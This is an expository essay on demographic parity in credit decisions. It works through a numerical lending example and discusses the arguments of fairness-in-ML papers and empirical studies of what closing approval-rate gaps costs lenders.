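*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example. A company has two loan adverts and shows the one with better terms to people with higher credit scores. A protected group makes up a tenth of the population, and nearly all its members have low scores. If the company must show the better advert to this group and to everyone else at the same rate, and must also treat people with similar scores alike, it can do little other than show everyone the same advert or pick adverts at random.

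Actual lenders see more than a score, so they can reduce the difference in approval rates by using other information about applicants. Zeng and colleagues show that under the best rule that doesn't use group membership directly, the lender in effect guesses each applicant's group from their other characteristics. The rule raises the cut-off for applicants who are more likely than average to belong to the group with the higher approval rate, and lowers it for those who probably belong to the other.

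### Levelling down

The policy of approving the best 200 in each group takes loans away from 200 people in group A and gives no extra loans to group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. They object that it harms people needlessly, shows a lack of equal concern for those affected and wastes an opportunity to help disadvantaged groups. They accept that it could be justified in principle, but argue that researchers in the field don't do the analysis needed to justify it.

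Approving the best 400 in each group earns the same profit, 400, and also has a difference of zero. Group B gets 200 more loans than under the single cut-off, and group A loses none. More of those loans default, so this policy isn't clearly better for borrowers, but the two policies are very different.

Even the most profitable policy with equal rates involves some levelling down. It refuses 100 people in group A on whom the lender would expect to make money, and these refusals don't fund the new loans in group B. If the lender approved them, it would make 400 loans in A instead of 300 and the same 300 loans in B, and profit would rise from 450 to 475. But the demographic parity difference would rise from zero to 17 points, so a lender with the difference as its target would have to reject a change that benefits the lender and group A without harming group B.

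This argument holds only if the lender can make more loans. If it had money for only 600 loans, each extra loan to group B would mean one fewer for group A, so A's loss would be a transfer to B rather than a waste.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with a minimum rate for every group. If the lender had to approve at least 50% of each group, its most profitable policy would be to make 400 loans in A and 300 in B. However, somebody would have to choose the minimum, and a lender could still meet it by lottery.

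Levelling down can also be the cheapest way to comply. *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) analyses a decision-maker who knows in advance which candidates will succeed. In the running example, such a lender would approve the 420 people in A and the 300 in B who will repay. To equalise the rates, it could lend to 120 people in B who will default, at a cost of 360, or refuse 120 people in A who will repay, forgoing 240, so it would refuse the 120 in A. With these payoffs, lending to defaulters is cheaper only if group A makes up more than 60% of applicants. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising lender never responds to an equal-rates rule by lending less to the group with the lower approval rate, but in this case it doesn't lend that group any more either.

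### Equal rates and badly chosen borrowers

Dwork and colleagues, who defined demographic parity, also raised some of the best-known objections to it. They give three examples in which approval rates are equal but the outcome is plainly unfair to individuals.

**Reduced utility.** An organisation can select two groups at the same rate and still choose the wrong people if it ignores group membership. For example, the most talented students in one group might go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the other group. An organisation that looks for talent among people with a finance background would then pick the less talented members of the first group. A lender could make a similar mistake by favouring long credit histories if one group included many recent immigrants who pay reliably but have short histories.

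In a **self-fulfilling prophecy**, a decision-maker deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their failures will justify discrimination later. Dwork and colleagues add that a milder version apparently occurs in recruitment, where some firms make sure they interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Their only source for this is a private communication.

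In subset targeting, an advertiser shows an advert to members of one group who are likely to want the product and to members of another who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advert at the same rate, but nearly all the customers come from the first group.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give an example close to the self-fulfilling prophecy, and Fairlearn quotes it in its guide to the metric. A company hires from groups A and B at the same rate, but selects carefully from A and carelessly from B. The people it hires from B then perform worse, and the group acquires a bad track record.

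The running example shows how large this effect can be. If the lender approves the best 300 applicants in group A and holds a lottery in group B, 85% of its borrowers in A and 50% of those in B repay. An analyst looking only at the loan records would see a gap of 35 points, although the groups' base rates differ by 20. If the lender had chosen as carefully in B, 65% of its borrowers there would have repaid, so the lottery accounts for 15 of the 35 points. A lender that wanted to discredit group B could approve its 300 weakest applicants, of whom 35% would repay, and the demographic parity difference would still be zero.

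*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) calls this the "laziness" of the metric. It points out that a prejudiced decision-maker can exploit several fairness measures in this way, but that demographic parity makes it particularly easy. Separation would expose the lender that chooses carefully in A and randomly in B, because that lender approves 25% of would-be defaulters in A and 50% in B.

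### Gaps in combined subgroups

Subset targeting works because an average can conceal the differences within a group. Suppose that half the applicants in each group of the running example are women, and that the lender approves 300 people in each group as follows:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 225 of 300 (75%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Group B | 75 of 300 (25%) | 225 of 300 (75%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
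| All | 300 of 600 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |

The difference is zero between groups A and B and between men and women, but 50 points across the four combined subgroups. A woman in group A has a third of the chance of approval that a man in her group has, but a lender that checks one characteristic at a time would find no difference. Makhlouf and colleagues mention Black women as particularly likely to face discrimination that shows up only when race and gender are combined.

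If all four subgroups had the same approval rate, the overall rates for each characteristic would also match, so an auditor can test only the combined subgroups. But five racial groups, two sexes and six age bands already make 60 subgroups, many of them too small for a reliable rate.

An auditor can test only the subgroups that appear in the data. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser that must turn away people with HIV and people without it at equal rates. It could comply by turning away everyone with AIDS and a matching share of the people without HIV. Nobody would notice without a record of who has AIDS.

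### Does the profit motive prevent careless selection?

In many of these examples, the decision-maker needlessly gives up profit. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) argues that this is a reason to combine demographic parity with the pursuit of the best results, not to abandon it. A university that wants the best students and must admit the same share of each racial group will admit the top scorers in each. Likewise, the lender that approves group B applicants by lottery could double its profit, from 225 to 450, by choosing them carefully, and its demographic parity difference would remain zero.

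They also consider the result fair in its own right, because people with the same standing within their group get the same treatment. Someone who compares applicants across groups will disagree, because the lender refuses the applicant with a 65% chance of repaying and approves the one with a 55% chance.

The reply deals with deliberate sabotage by a lender that cares about profit, and it rules out lotteries wherever the lender can tell good risks from bad. Xu and Strohmer overstate the case in their 2024 paper when they write that maximising utility ensures careful selection in every group, whatever its size. Their method starts from existing predictions and assumes that these are as good as possible. A lender can rank people only by the probabilities it has estimated, and if the estimates for one group are mostly noise, picking the top of that group's ranking is little better than a lottery.

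Suppose the lender in the running example has good data on group A but knows only that half of group B's applicants would repay. Every loan in B has an expected loss of 0.5. To keep the approval rates equal, the lender has to pair each loan in A with one in B, which is worth doing only in A's three best bands, where a loan earns more than 0.5. The most profitable policy with equal rates is therefore to approve the best 300 applicants in A and 300 at random in B, for a profit of 225. A lender with no ill will thus makes the careless selection that the profit motive was supposed to rule out, because the rule leaves it no better option.

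The lender could collect better data on group B, but this would be profitable only if the group were large enough. With 600 applicants in B, choosing carefully is worth 225. With 60 applicants and the same approval rate, it would be worth about 23, but a good model might cost about as much to develop as it would for 600. Lenders often have the least incentive to improve their data on the groups they know least about, because those groups are often small.

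The profit motive doesn't prevent the other problems either. Xu and Strohmer say that imposing equal rates generally reduces utility, and suggest that decision-makers choose how much of a reduction to accept. But the organisation in Dwork and colleagues' example already wants the best people, and fails to choose them because it misreads the signs of talent in one group. Maximising profit can even cause subset targeting, which Xu and Strohmer don't claim to solve. If 225 of the 300 best risks in group A are men and 225 of the 300 best in group B are women, a lender that maximises profit under equal rates will produce the approvals in the table above.

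A lender that has to approve group B's applicants at random, because it can't tell them apart, at least learns which of them repay. It has an expected loss on each of them, so without the rule it would lend to none, earn 400 from group A alone and never find out who in B repays. Equal approval rates would cost it 175 in the first round but give it 300 repayment records from a random sample of group B, which it could use to choose among later applicants.

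## Is it a fault to ignore ability to repay?

A careful lender can sometimes avoid choosing its borrowers badly, but the most common objection to demographic parity applies even to a lender that chooses well. The difference in approval rates contains no information about repayment, so a lender that closes it may have to lend to the wrong people. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A lender should approve the applicants most likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.
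2. Good risks make up a larger share of one group's applicants than of the other's.
3. Equal approval rates therefore require the lender to refuse good risks in one group or accept bad ones in the other.

The lender in the running example turned away 100 good risks in group A and accepted 100 bad ones in group B to equalise approval rates.

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two standard objections to demographic parity, that it isn't meritocratic and that it reduces efficiency. The lender is concerned with efficiency because the policy costs it money. A refused applicant can object on merit if the lender approved someone who was a worse risk. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) restates the objection about merit, saying that independence can give groups with different levels of merit the same expected outcome.

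"Merit" is an odd word for repayment, since people often default because they lose a job or fall ill. But the first premise doesn't depend on repayers deserving credit. Hertweck and Heitz note in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* that it may be legitimate to refuse a loan to someone who can't repay it, even if that person isn't to blame.

The second premise is about the share of applicants above the cut-off, which isn't the same as the base rate. Suppose half of one group has a 90% chance of repaying and the other half has a 50% chance, while in a second group half has a 70% chance and half has a 30% chance. The base rates are 70% and 50%, yet a cut-off of 60% approves half of each group. Different base rates make a conflict likely, but they guarantee one only if the lender can predict perfectly.

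### A lender that makes no mistakes

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) illustrate the objection with perfect prediction in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In the running example, a lender that knew exactly who would repay would have a demographic parity difference of 20 percentage points, the same as the difference in base rates, and could close it only by making decisions it knew were wrong. Hardt and colleagues write that perfect prediction "can hardly be considered discriminatory", so a fairness rule that forbids it must be wrong.

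They propose separation instead, which they call "equalized odds", and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. A lender with perfect predictions satisfies both, because it approves every repayer and no defaulter in either group. Both conditions become easier to meet as predictions improve, which gives the lender a reason to collect better information about groups it understands poorly.

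The example helps lenders less than it seems to. With perfect foresight, the difference would be 20 points, but the lender's actual cut-off of 60% produces a difference of 33. The other 13 points come from the lender's mistakes, which give group A 20 fewer loans than perfect foresight would, and group B 100 fewer. Someone in group B who would have repaid could accept Hardt and colleagues' argument about perfect prediction and still object to being refused.

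### Why the principles conflict

The perfect predictor is a special case of a more general conflict between independence and separation. Let π_A and π_B be the groups' base rates, and suppose separation holds, so the groups share one true positive rate, TPR, and one false positive rate, FPR. Each group's approvals consist of repayers and defaulters, so the approval rates are:

Group A: π_A × TPR + (1 − π_A) × FPR

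Group B: π_B × TPR + (1 − π_B) × FPR

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the demographic parity difference:

(π_A − π_B) × (TPR − FPR)

Independence requires this to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. In the second case, its decisions distinguish repayers from defaulters no better than a lottery would. The formula also shows that, among lenders that satisfy separation, those better at telling repayers from defaulters have larger differences in approval rates.

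Bargh and colleagues prove this result and illustrate it with their hypothetical mortgage bank. It has 6,000 applicants with long careers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. If, in each group, the bank selects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The gap is 9 points, which is the 23-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.4.

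The bank could close the gap by selecting 30% of each group at random. Or it could keep selecting 70% of repayers in both groups, but select only 10% of non-repayers among experienced workers and 26% among young workers. The second option satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, so the proof rules out combining demographic parity with full separation, but not with equal opportunity, which is a weaker condition. Bargh and colleagues advise checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity.

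Independence also conflicts with sufficiency. Lecture slides by Shah, for a computer science course at the University of Toronto, give a short proof. A group's base rate is an average of two repayment rates:

base rate = approval rate × repayment rate among the approved + refusal rate × repayment rate among the refused

Under independence, the groups have the same approval and refusal rates. Under sufficiency, the repayment rate among approved applicants is the same in both groups, and so is the rate among refused applicants. A group's base rate is the average of those two repayment rates, weighted by its approval and refusal rates, so the groups' base rates must be equal too.

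Cut-offs of 70% for group A and 50% for group B show both conflicts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 61% | 65% |
| Approval rate among those who would default | 25% | 35% |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 15% | 35% |
| Default rate among refused applicants, had they borrowed | 45% | 65% |

Under the single cut-off, the lender approved 76% of the creditworthy applicants in A and 47% of those in B. With equal approval rates, creditworthy applicants in B have a slightly better chance of approval than those in A, but approved borrowers in B are more than twice as likely to default as those in A. The 20-point difference in base rates reappears among both approved and refused applicants, and the lender could not remove it from both groups while keeping approval rates equal, whichever applicants it chose.

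### Can lenders trust their repayment records?

This algebra doesn't show which principle a lender should give up. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and of Hardt and colleagues, and finds the case against independence "rather weak". Defenders of demographic parity usually begin with the repayment data. A perfect predictor of Y is only as fair as Y itself, and a lender's Y is the repayment outcome recorded in a database.

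Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish between the qualities a decision-maker would like to use and the measurements it has. In lending, the quality is the applicant's ability to repay, and the measurements are items such as income and past defaults. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so the decision-maker has to make an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

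- **"What you see is what you get"** is the assumption that the measurements reflect the underlying quality accurately, apart from small errors.
- **"We're all equal"** is the assumption that the groups have essentially the same distribution of the underlying quality, so any substantial difference in the measurements comes from the measuring.

They prove that if the groups really are equal, equalising outcomes guarantees that the decision process doesn't introduce a difference between them. If the groups differ, equalising outcomes discriminates against the group that performs better, because its members receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend demographic parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome untrustworthy, and call it misleading where base rates differ.

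*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group will have a higher recorded reoffending rate even if both groups reoffend equally often. Binns describes a lending equivalent in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Suppose lenders give men more leeway over late payments than they give women. Men and women who are equally good at repaying will then have different credit histories, and a model fitted to those histories will underrate women.

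Loan terms can have a similar effect. If lenders have charged one group higher interest, its borrowers have had larger instalments, and some who would have managed at the ordinary rate will have defaulted. A model that doesn't account for the terms will treat those defaults as evidence about the applicants.

The running example shows how much could depend on the records. Suppose they make everyone in group B look 20 points riskier than they are. People in B's 20–30% band then really have a 45% chance of repaying, those in the next band have a 55% chance, and so on, which makes the two groups identical. The lender doesn't know this, but its actual profit depends on the true probabilities:

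| Policy | Profit the lender expects | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off of 60% on the recorded risk | 500 | 700 |
| Equal approval rates (cut-offs of 70% and 50%) | 450 | 750 |
| Approve the best 400 in each group | 400 | 800 |

Equal approval rates earn the lender an extra 50, though they appear to cost it 50. In this case, the efficiency objection is mistaken on its own terms. The lender still makes too few loans in both groups, because it used the faulty records to choose the shared approval rate.

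If the records overstate the risk of everyone in B by the same amount, equal rates earn more than the single cut-off only when the error is above 10 points, which is half the recorded difference in base rates. With a smaller error, the single cut-off is more profitable even though the records are biased. The lender therefore needs some idea of how large the error is, but it doesn't have to either trust its data completely or assume that the groups are equal. It can't work out the size of the error from a difference in credit scores alone, such as the one between racial groups in the Federal Reserve data.

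Thin credit files, which contain few past loans, can instead make predictions imprecise without making them wrong on average. The earlier lender that knew only group B's average wasn't biased about the group as a whole, but it couldn't identify the group's 200 good risks. Requiring equal approval rates therefore only made it choose among group B's applicants at random.

### If the difference in repayment is real but unjust

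Defenders of demographic parity can also accept that the repayment records are accurate but object to the circumstances behind them. In Binns's example, women might repay less often because more of them are single parents, which makes repayment harder. The lender would be measuring risk correctly, but the difference in risk might come from unfair social arrangements.

Friedler and colleagues treat this as another version of "we're all equal", in which the decision-maker acts as if the groups were equal because their differences come from factors outside people's control. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argue that this conflates two ideas. They distinguish people's potential at birth, the abilities they develop and the measurements of those abilities. Measurement bias distorts the measurements, while what they call life's bias affects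 how far people develop their potential.

The people harmed by either kind of bias aren't responsible for it. A woman doesn't control how lenient a bank is with men, and nobody chooses the family or neighbourhood they grow up in. If it is unfair for people to be disadvantaged by biased measurements, it seems unfair for them to be disadvantaged by unequal circumstances too.

Hertweck and colleagues add that not every inequality of circumstance is unjust. They discuss the view that parents do nothing wrong by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them, would disagree. The philosopher John Rawls allowed some inequalities that come from natural talent, provided that social class doesn't shape them and the worst-off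 benefit. Many existing inequalities would be unjust under both theories, but luck egalitarians and Rawlsians wouldn't always agree on which differences in repayment a lender should disregard.

These distinctions suggest a rule: require equal rates if, and only if, the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or injustice has made them differ. Hertweck and colleagues give a counterexample to each half of the rule.

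In the first case, all babies start with the same risk of a severe disorder, but discrimination has left the mothers in one group living near chemical factories, and the pollution raises their babies' risk. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. Doctors can predict perfectly which babies need it, so they will treat a larger share of the group exposed to pollution. The difference comes from injustice, but equalising treatment rates would mean withholding the treatment from a baby who needs it or giving it to one who doesn't. Equal rates would be wrong because nobody has a reason to want a different decision.

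This argument supplies a premise missing from Hardt and colleagues' claim that a perfect predictor can hardly discriminate. No one has grounds to complain about perfect prediction if everyone gets the decision that is best for them. Lending meets this condition only if people who would default are better off without a loan, which is often but not always true. Actual lenders also refuse many people who would have repaid, and those people have a reason to want a different decision.

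The second counterexample involves rescue drones in a flood. Drones save more lives per trip in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so the system that saves the most people sends nearly all the drones to the city. One group lives mainly in the city and the other mainly in the suburbs, and members of the city group are ten times as likely to be saved. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has the same claim to rescue, so the groups should have more equal chances even though no injustice caused them to live apart. They don't insist on full equality because they accept that it has to be balanced against the number of lives saved.

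If loans were like rescues, demographic parity could be justified without assuming biased records or past injustice. The comparison is weak for most credit, because borrowers have to repay the money and someone bears the loss if they don't. It is stronger where people can't do without a loan, such as when they need a car to get to work and have no savings. Even then, the argument supports giving equal access some weight, but not requiring a parity difference of zero.

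### What each metric assumes about justice

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, show that the standard metrics differ in their assumptions about who has a claim to what. They break a fairness metric down into four choices: how much each decision benefits or harms the people it affects, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims, and what counts as a just distribution.

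Under demographic parity, every applicant has the same claim to a loan, and a loan is worth the same to someone who repays it as to someone who defaults. Only people who would repay have a claim under equal opportunity, and the effects on everyone else don't count. Both conditions require equality between groups, even if it leaves everyone worse off. Baumann and colleagues consider all these assumptions disputable. They ask, for example, whether a lender should ignore any benefit a loan might have for someone who can't repay it, or the consequences for those who default.

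A medical example shows what happens when the assumption about benefits is wrong. A new drug cures a cancer but causes serious side effects in some patients, and members of a minority group are more likely to have them. With the paper's numbers, treatment is worthwhile for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. The hospital treats everyone who meets that threshold, so it treats a smaller share of minority patients than of majority patients. To equalise the rates, it would have to treat minority patients who could expect to be worse off, or withhold the drug from majority patients who could expect to benefit.

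Baumann and colleagues also allow for other ideas of a just distribution. A decision-maker could make the worst-off group as well off as possible, give extra weight to that group's interests, or make sure every group reaches a minimum level. Someone who thinks group B has been treated unjustly could therefore support giving it more loans without supporting equal approval rates.

### Better data, or another institution

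A critic can accept that repayment records are biased and conclude that the lender should correct them. If leniency towards men distorts their credit histories, the lender could record every late payment the same way. If it knew that its model underrated group B by 20 points, it could add 20 points to B's scores and go back to a single cut-off, which would earn 800 in the example above instead of 750. Similarly, *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) accepts that current base rates may be a poor guide if historical mistreatment explains the difference between them, but it recommends finding out why they differ and building those reasons into the model.

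This is a good reply to someone who objects only to the measurements, but it is less convincing when the lender can't measure the error. Approving applicants at random would produce better data, but the Spanish loans show how costly that can be. Baumann and colleagues also point out that social inequalities persist in "better" data. Single parents would still find it harder to repay, though accurate records would show more precisely how much harder.

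Critics can also agree that the difference in repayment is unjust but deny that a single lender should correct it. In the running example, the burden of equal approval rates falls on the lender and on 100 applicants in group A. Those applicants didn't cause the injustice, and they aren't the best-off members of their group, because the lender still approves everyone above them. The 100 people in group B who gain a loan have a 55% chance of repaying, while those with a 25% or 35% chance, who may have suffered most from the injustice, still don't get one.

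A government could spread the cost more widely by paying the lender 100 to cover the expected losses. The lender could then approve the best 400 applicants in each group and be no worse off than under its single cut-off. Nobody in group A would lose a loan, and group B would get 200 more, though many of the extra borrowers would default.

Defenders can answer that such a scheme may not exist, and that lenders that once excluded a group share responsibility for its position. Hertweck and Heitz distinguish what is fair to applicants from what is reasonable to ask of a lender. An unequal approval rate might be unfair to group B even if it were unreasonable to ask one company to bear the cost of removing it. The point about responsibility is therefore a better argument against imposing equal rates on a lender than against measuring the difference.

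### The alternatives have similar faults

Rejecting demographic parity because it ignores repayment might seem to favour separation or sufficiency, which both take repayment into account. But when predictions are imperfect, these principles can also require a lender to refuse better risks and accept worse ones. The table shows the most profitable policy in the running example under each condition:

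| Condition | Approval rate, A and B | Approval rate among those who would repay, A and B | Repayment rate among the approved, A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single cut-off of 60%) | 67%, 33% | 76%, 47% | 80%, 70% | 500 |
| Demographic parity | 50%, 50% | 61%, 65% | 85%, 65% | 450 |
| Equal opportunity | 55%, 50% | 65%, 65% | 83%, 65% | 457 |
| Sufficiency | 83%, 17% | 89%, 25% | 75%, 75% | 450 |

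Equal opportunity leads to almost the same policy here as demographic parity. The lender approves the same 300 people in group B and about 28 more in group A, drawn at random from the 60–70% band. It still refuses 72 people in A with a 65% chance of repaying while approving 100 in B with a 55% chance. Anyone who rejects demographic parity for treating these applicants unfairly has nearly as much reason to reject equal opportunity. The two conditions won't always be this close. Hardt and colleagues report that, in their experiments with credit scores, equal opportunity preserves much more of the benefit of accurate prediction than demographic parity does.

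Separation also relies on the recorded outcome. Hertweck and Heitz say separation is appropriate only if that outcome isn't biased with respect to group. If a bank records men's late payments as on time, some of the men it counts as good borrowers are no better than women it counts as bad ones. Equal approval rates among recorded repayers would carry that bias into new decisions.

Sufficiency requires equal repayment rates among approved borrowers, so the lender has to lower the cut-off for group A to 50% and raise it for group B to 70%. It then approves 500 people in A and 100 in B, half as many from B as under the single cut-off. Group A's very safe applicants raise its average, so the lender has to add riskier ones to bring it down to B's level. The lender can't raise B's repayment rate above 75%, because nobody in B has a better chance of repaying than that. *On the Societal Impact of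 Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports other cases where constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

Benger and Ligett (2026) explain in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that applying one cut-off to everyone generally violates sufficiency, even if the score gives every applicant's true probability of repayment. Default rates among approved borrowers can therefore differ between groups, as they did in the example with the single cut-off of 60%.

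The economist Gary Becker's well-known test for discrimination, which compares repayment rates among approved borrowers, has the same problem. Hertweck and Heitz describe a bank that requires a 30% chance of repayment from men and 70% from women. The women it approves will repay much more often, which exposes the double standard. But repayment rates alone can't prove whether a lender used the same cut-off for both groups. In the running example, the lender passes the test only by holding group B to a higher standard.

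Many critics of demographic parity would therefore prefer the simpler rule of predicting repayment as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everyone. A lender that follows this rule doesn't knowingly refuse a better risk in favour of a worse one. But the rule depends on the quality of the predictions and doesn't require the lender to improve them. A lender that knows only group B's average can follow it and still turn away every creditworthy applicant in B.

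## How much does closing the gap cost a lender?

In the running example, equalizing approval rates lowers the lender's profit by 10%, from 500 to 450. Studies of actual credit records have found losses ranging from zero to about half the lender's profit. Part of that range comes from differences in the applicants, and much of the rest comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

### The fewest mistakes a lender can make

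Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a lender approves two groups at the same rate, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, whatever model the lender uses. A group's error rate here is the share of its applicants whom the lender wrongly approves or refuses.

The proof is short. If 70% of a group would repay and the lender approves only 50% of the group, it must be refusing at least 20% who would have repaid. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its approval rate and its base rate. With a shared approval rate r and base rates π_A and π_B:

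error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |π_A − r| + |r − π_B| ≥ |π_A − π_B|

The last step holds because going from π_A to π_B by way of r can't be shorter than going directly.

In the running example, the limit is 20 percentage points. A lender with perfect foresight would reach it exactly, because its only mistakes would be refusing 120 repayers in group A. The actual lender is far above it. When it approves the best 300 applicants in each group, it makes 210 mistakes in each, so the two error rates add up to 70 points. They already added up to 67 under the single cut-off, so equal approval rates add only about 3 points, and most of the lender's mistakes come from imperfect predictions.

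The limit is also a poor guide to profit. If the lender approved the best 400 applicants in each group, it would make 400 mistakes, as it would under the single cut-off, but earn 100 less. This is because more of the mistakes would be defaults, which cost 3 each, and fewer would be wrong refusals, which cost 2 each in lost earnings.

Zhao and Gordon also show that the limit falls if the lender leaves some of the gap open. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the demographic parity difference. They tested this on the Adult data, in which 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. They trained one neural network to predict high earners and a second to guess each person's gender from the first network's internal calculations, and penalised the first network whenever the second succeeded.

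Without the penalty, the gap in positive predictions was 18.9 points and 15.7% of predictions were wrong. A moderate penalty cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised the error rate to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as large cut the gap to 2.8 points, but the error rate rose to 20.1%. The theoretical limit rose by less than half a point in that last step, so the heavy penalty probably increased errors more than parity required.

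### The FICO study

Hardt and colleagues estimated the effect on profit using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which they call FICO scores after the brand. The data cover four racial groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. They counted a person as a defaulter if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score didn't default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a lender breaks even at 82%, which means that a default costs about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns. They then found the most profitable cut-offs under each fairness condition. The table sets their results beside those for the running example:

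| Policy | Share of maximum profit, FICO study | Share of maximum profit, running example |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 91% |
| Separation (equalised odds) | 80.2% | 86% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 90% |

In the FICO data, using one cut-off for everyone earns a lender slightly less than using separate cut-offs, because a given score doesn't imply the same default rate in every group. Demographic parity costs 30.2% of the maximum profit, more than four times as much as equal opportunity. With one cut-off, Black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white people who would repay, but under demographic parity they are more likely to qualify.

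Separation is expensive because the scores are less accurate for minority groups. To equalise both kinds of error, the lender has to make its decisions for every group as inaccurate as those for the group it predicts worst, which means deciding some applications by lottery. In the running example, separation therefore costs the lender more than demographic parity, so the cost ranking in the FICO study isn't a general rule.

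The 30% figure isn't a forecast for a present-day lender. The scores are more than 20 years old, the profits are based on an assumed break-even point rather than any lender's accounts, and the definition of default is very broad. According to Hardt and colleagues, people with an 18% chance of defaulting on any account have about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. They used the broad measure because a higher default rate makes the differences between the fairness conditions easier to see.

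### Partial and full correction

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) compared eight correction methods on seven credit data sets. The data sets have between 1,000 and 307,511 records, with default rates from 4% to 33%. The study compared people under 25 with older people, so its results may not carry over to race or gender.

The study measured profit per euro lent. A repaid loan earns the lender 26.64 cents per euro. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses nothing in 55% of cases and the whole loan in 10%. Losses in the other 35% are spread evenly between those extremes, so the average loss on a default is 27.5 cents per euro. The measure also subtracts the interest the lender misses when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

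Some of the methods change the training data, some change how the model learns and some adjust the finished model's output. The table shows the average change compared with an uncorrected model:

| Method | What it changes | Profit | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Training data | −23% | −66% |
| Disparate impact remover | Training data | −11% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | Learning | −4% | −12% |
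| Adversarial debiasing | Learning | −14% | −9% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Learning | −7% | +7% |
| Reject option classification | Output | −31% | −75% |
| Equalised odds processor | Output | −60% | −26% |
| Platt scaling | Output | −27% | +85% |

Reject option classification, which closed the gap the most, changes decisions only where the model is least certain, approving younger applicants and refusing older ones. The prejudice remover, which cost the least, penalises a model during training if its predictions carry information about group membership. Several of the other methods did little to narrow the gap in approval rates, which isn't surprising because they target separation or sufficiency instead.

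The averages hide large differences between data sets. Reject option classification cut the gap from 33 points to 5 in data from the consumer lender Home Credit, and profit fell by about 5%. In a data set from a 2010 data-mining competition, it cut the gap from 43 points to 8, but profit fell by 42%. In the UK data, the gap fell from 31 points to 6 and profit didn't fall.

Kozodoi and colleagues' best-known figures concern separation rather than overall approval rates. Their measure averages the gap between the groups' approval rates among people who would repay and the same gap among people who would default. In the running example, this average is 27 points under the single cut-off. They found that a lender could bring the measure below 20 points at an average cost of 4.9% of profit, but that eliminating it cost more than 35%. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable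 level fairly cheaply.

The 20-point threshold is lenient, however. In three of the seven data sets, the average uncorrected model already met it. The measure can also be zero when the two gaps are large but cancel out because they run in opposite directions.

In the UK data, the percentages are also measured against a starting profit far below what a lender could earn, so a small loss in cents can look like a large share of profit. The uncorrected models approve 55% of applicants and earn 1.8 cents per euro. But 96% of the people in that data set repaid, so by the study's formula a lender that approved everyone would earn about 24 cents per euro and have no gap.

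Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation as the fairness measure for credit scoring. They argue that a default can hurt a borrower more than a refusal, so equal approval rates could harm a group in which fewer people can repay. Separation lets the approval rates differ. They consider sufficiency less suitable because models trained only for accuracy tend to satisfy it anyway, and because it allows a lender to refuse a larger share of the applicants who would repay in one group than in the other.

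They base this recommendation more on their argument about borrowers than on their results. Across the models they tested, the rank correlation between the approval gap and the separation measure was 0.95, so a model that did well on one nearly always did well on the other. Separation doesn't necessarily protect borrowers from default either. In the running example, the most profitable policy under separation approves the same 300 people in group B as demographic parity does, and the same 105 of them default.

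### Changing one variable

A lender may be able to close a gap by changing how its model uses one variable. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin first test whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, and then look for the variables behind it. Their test for demographic parity is the standard chi-squared test, which compares the number of approvals in each group with the number expected if approval were unrelated to group.

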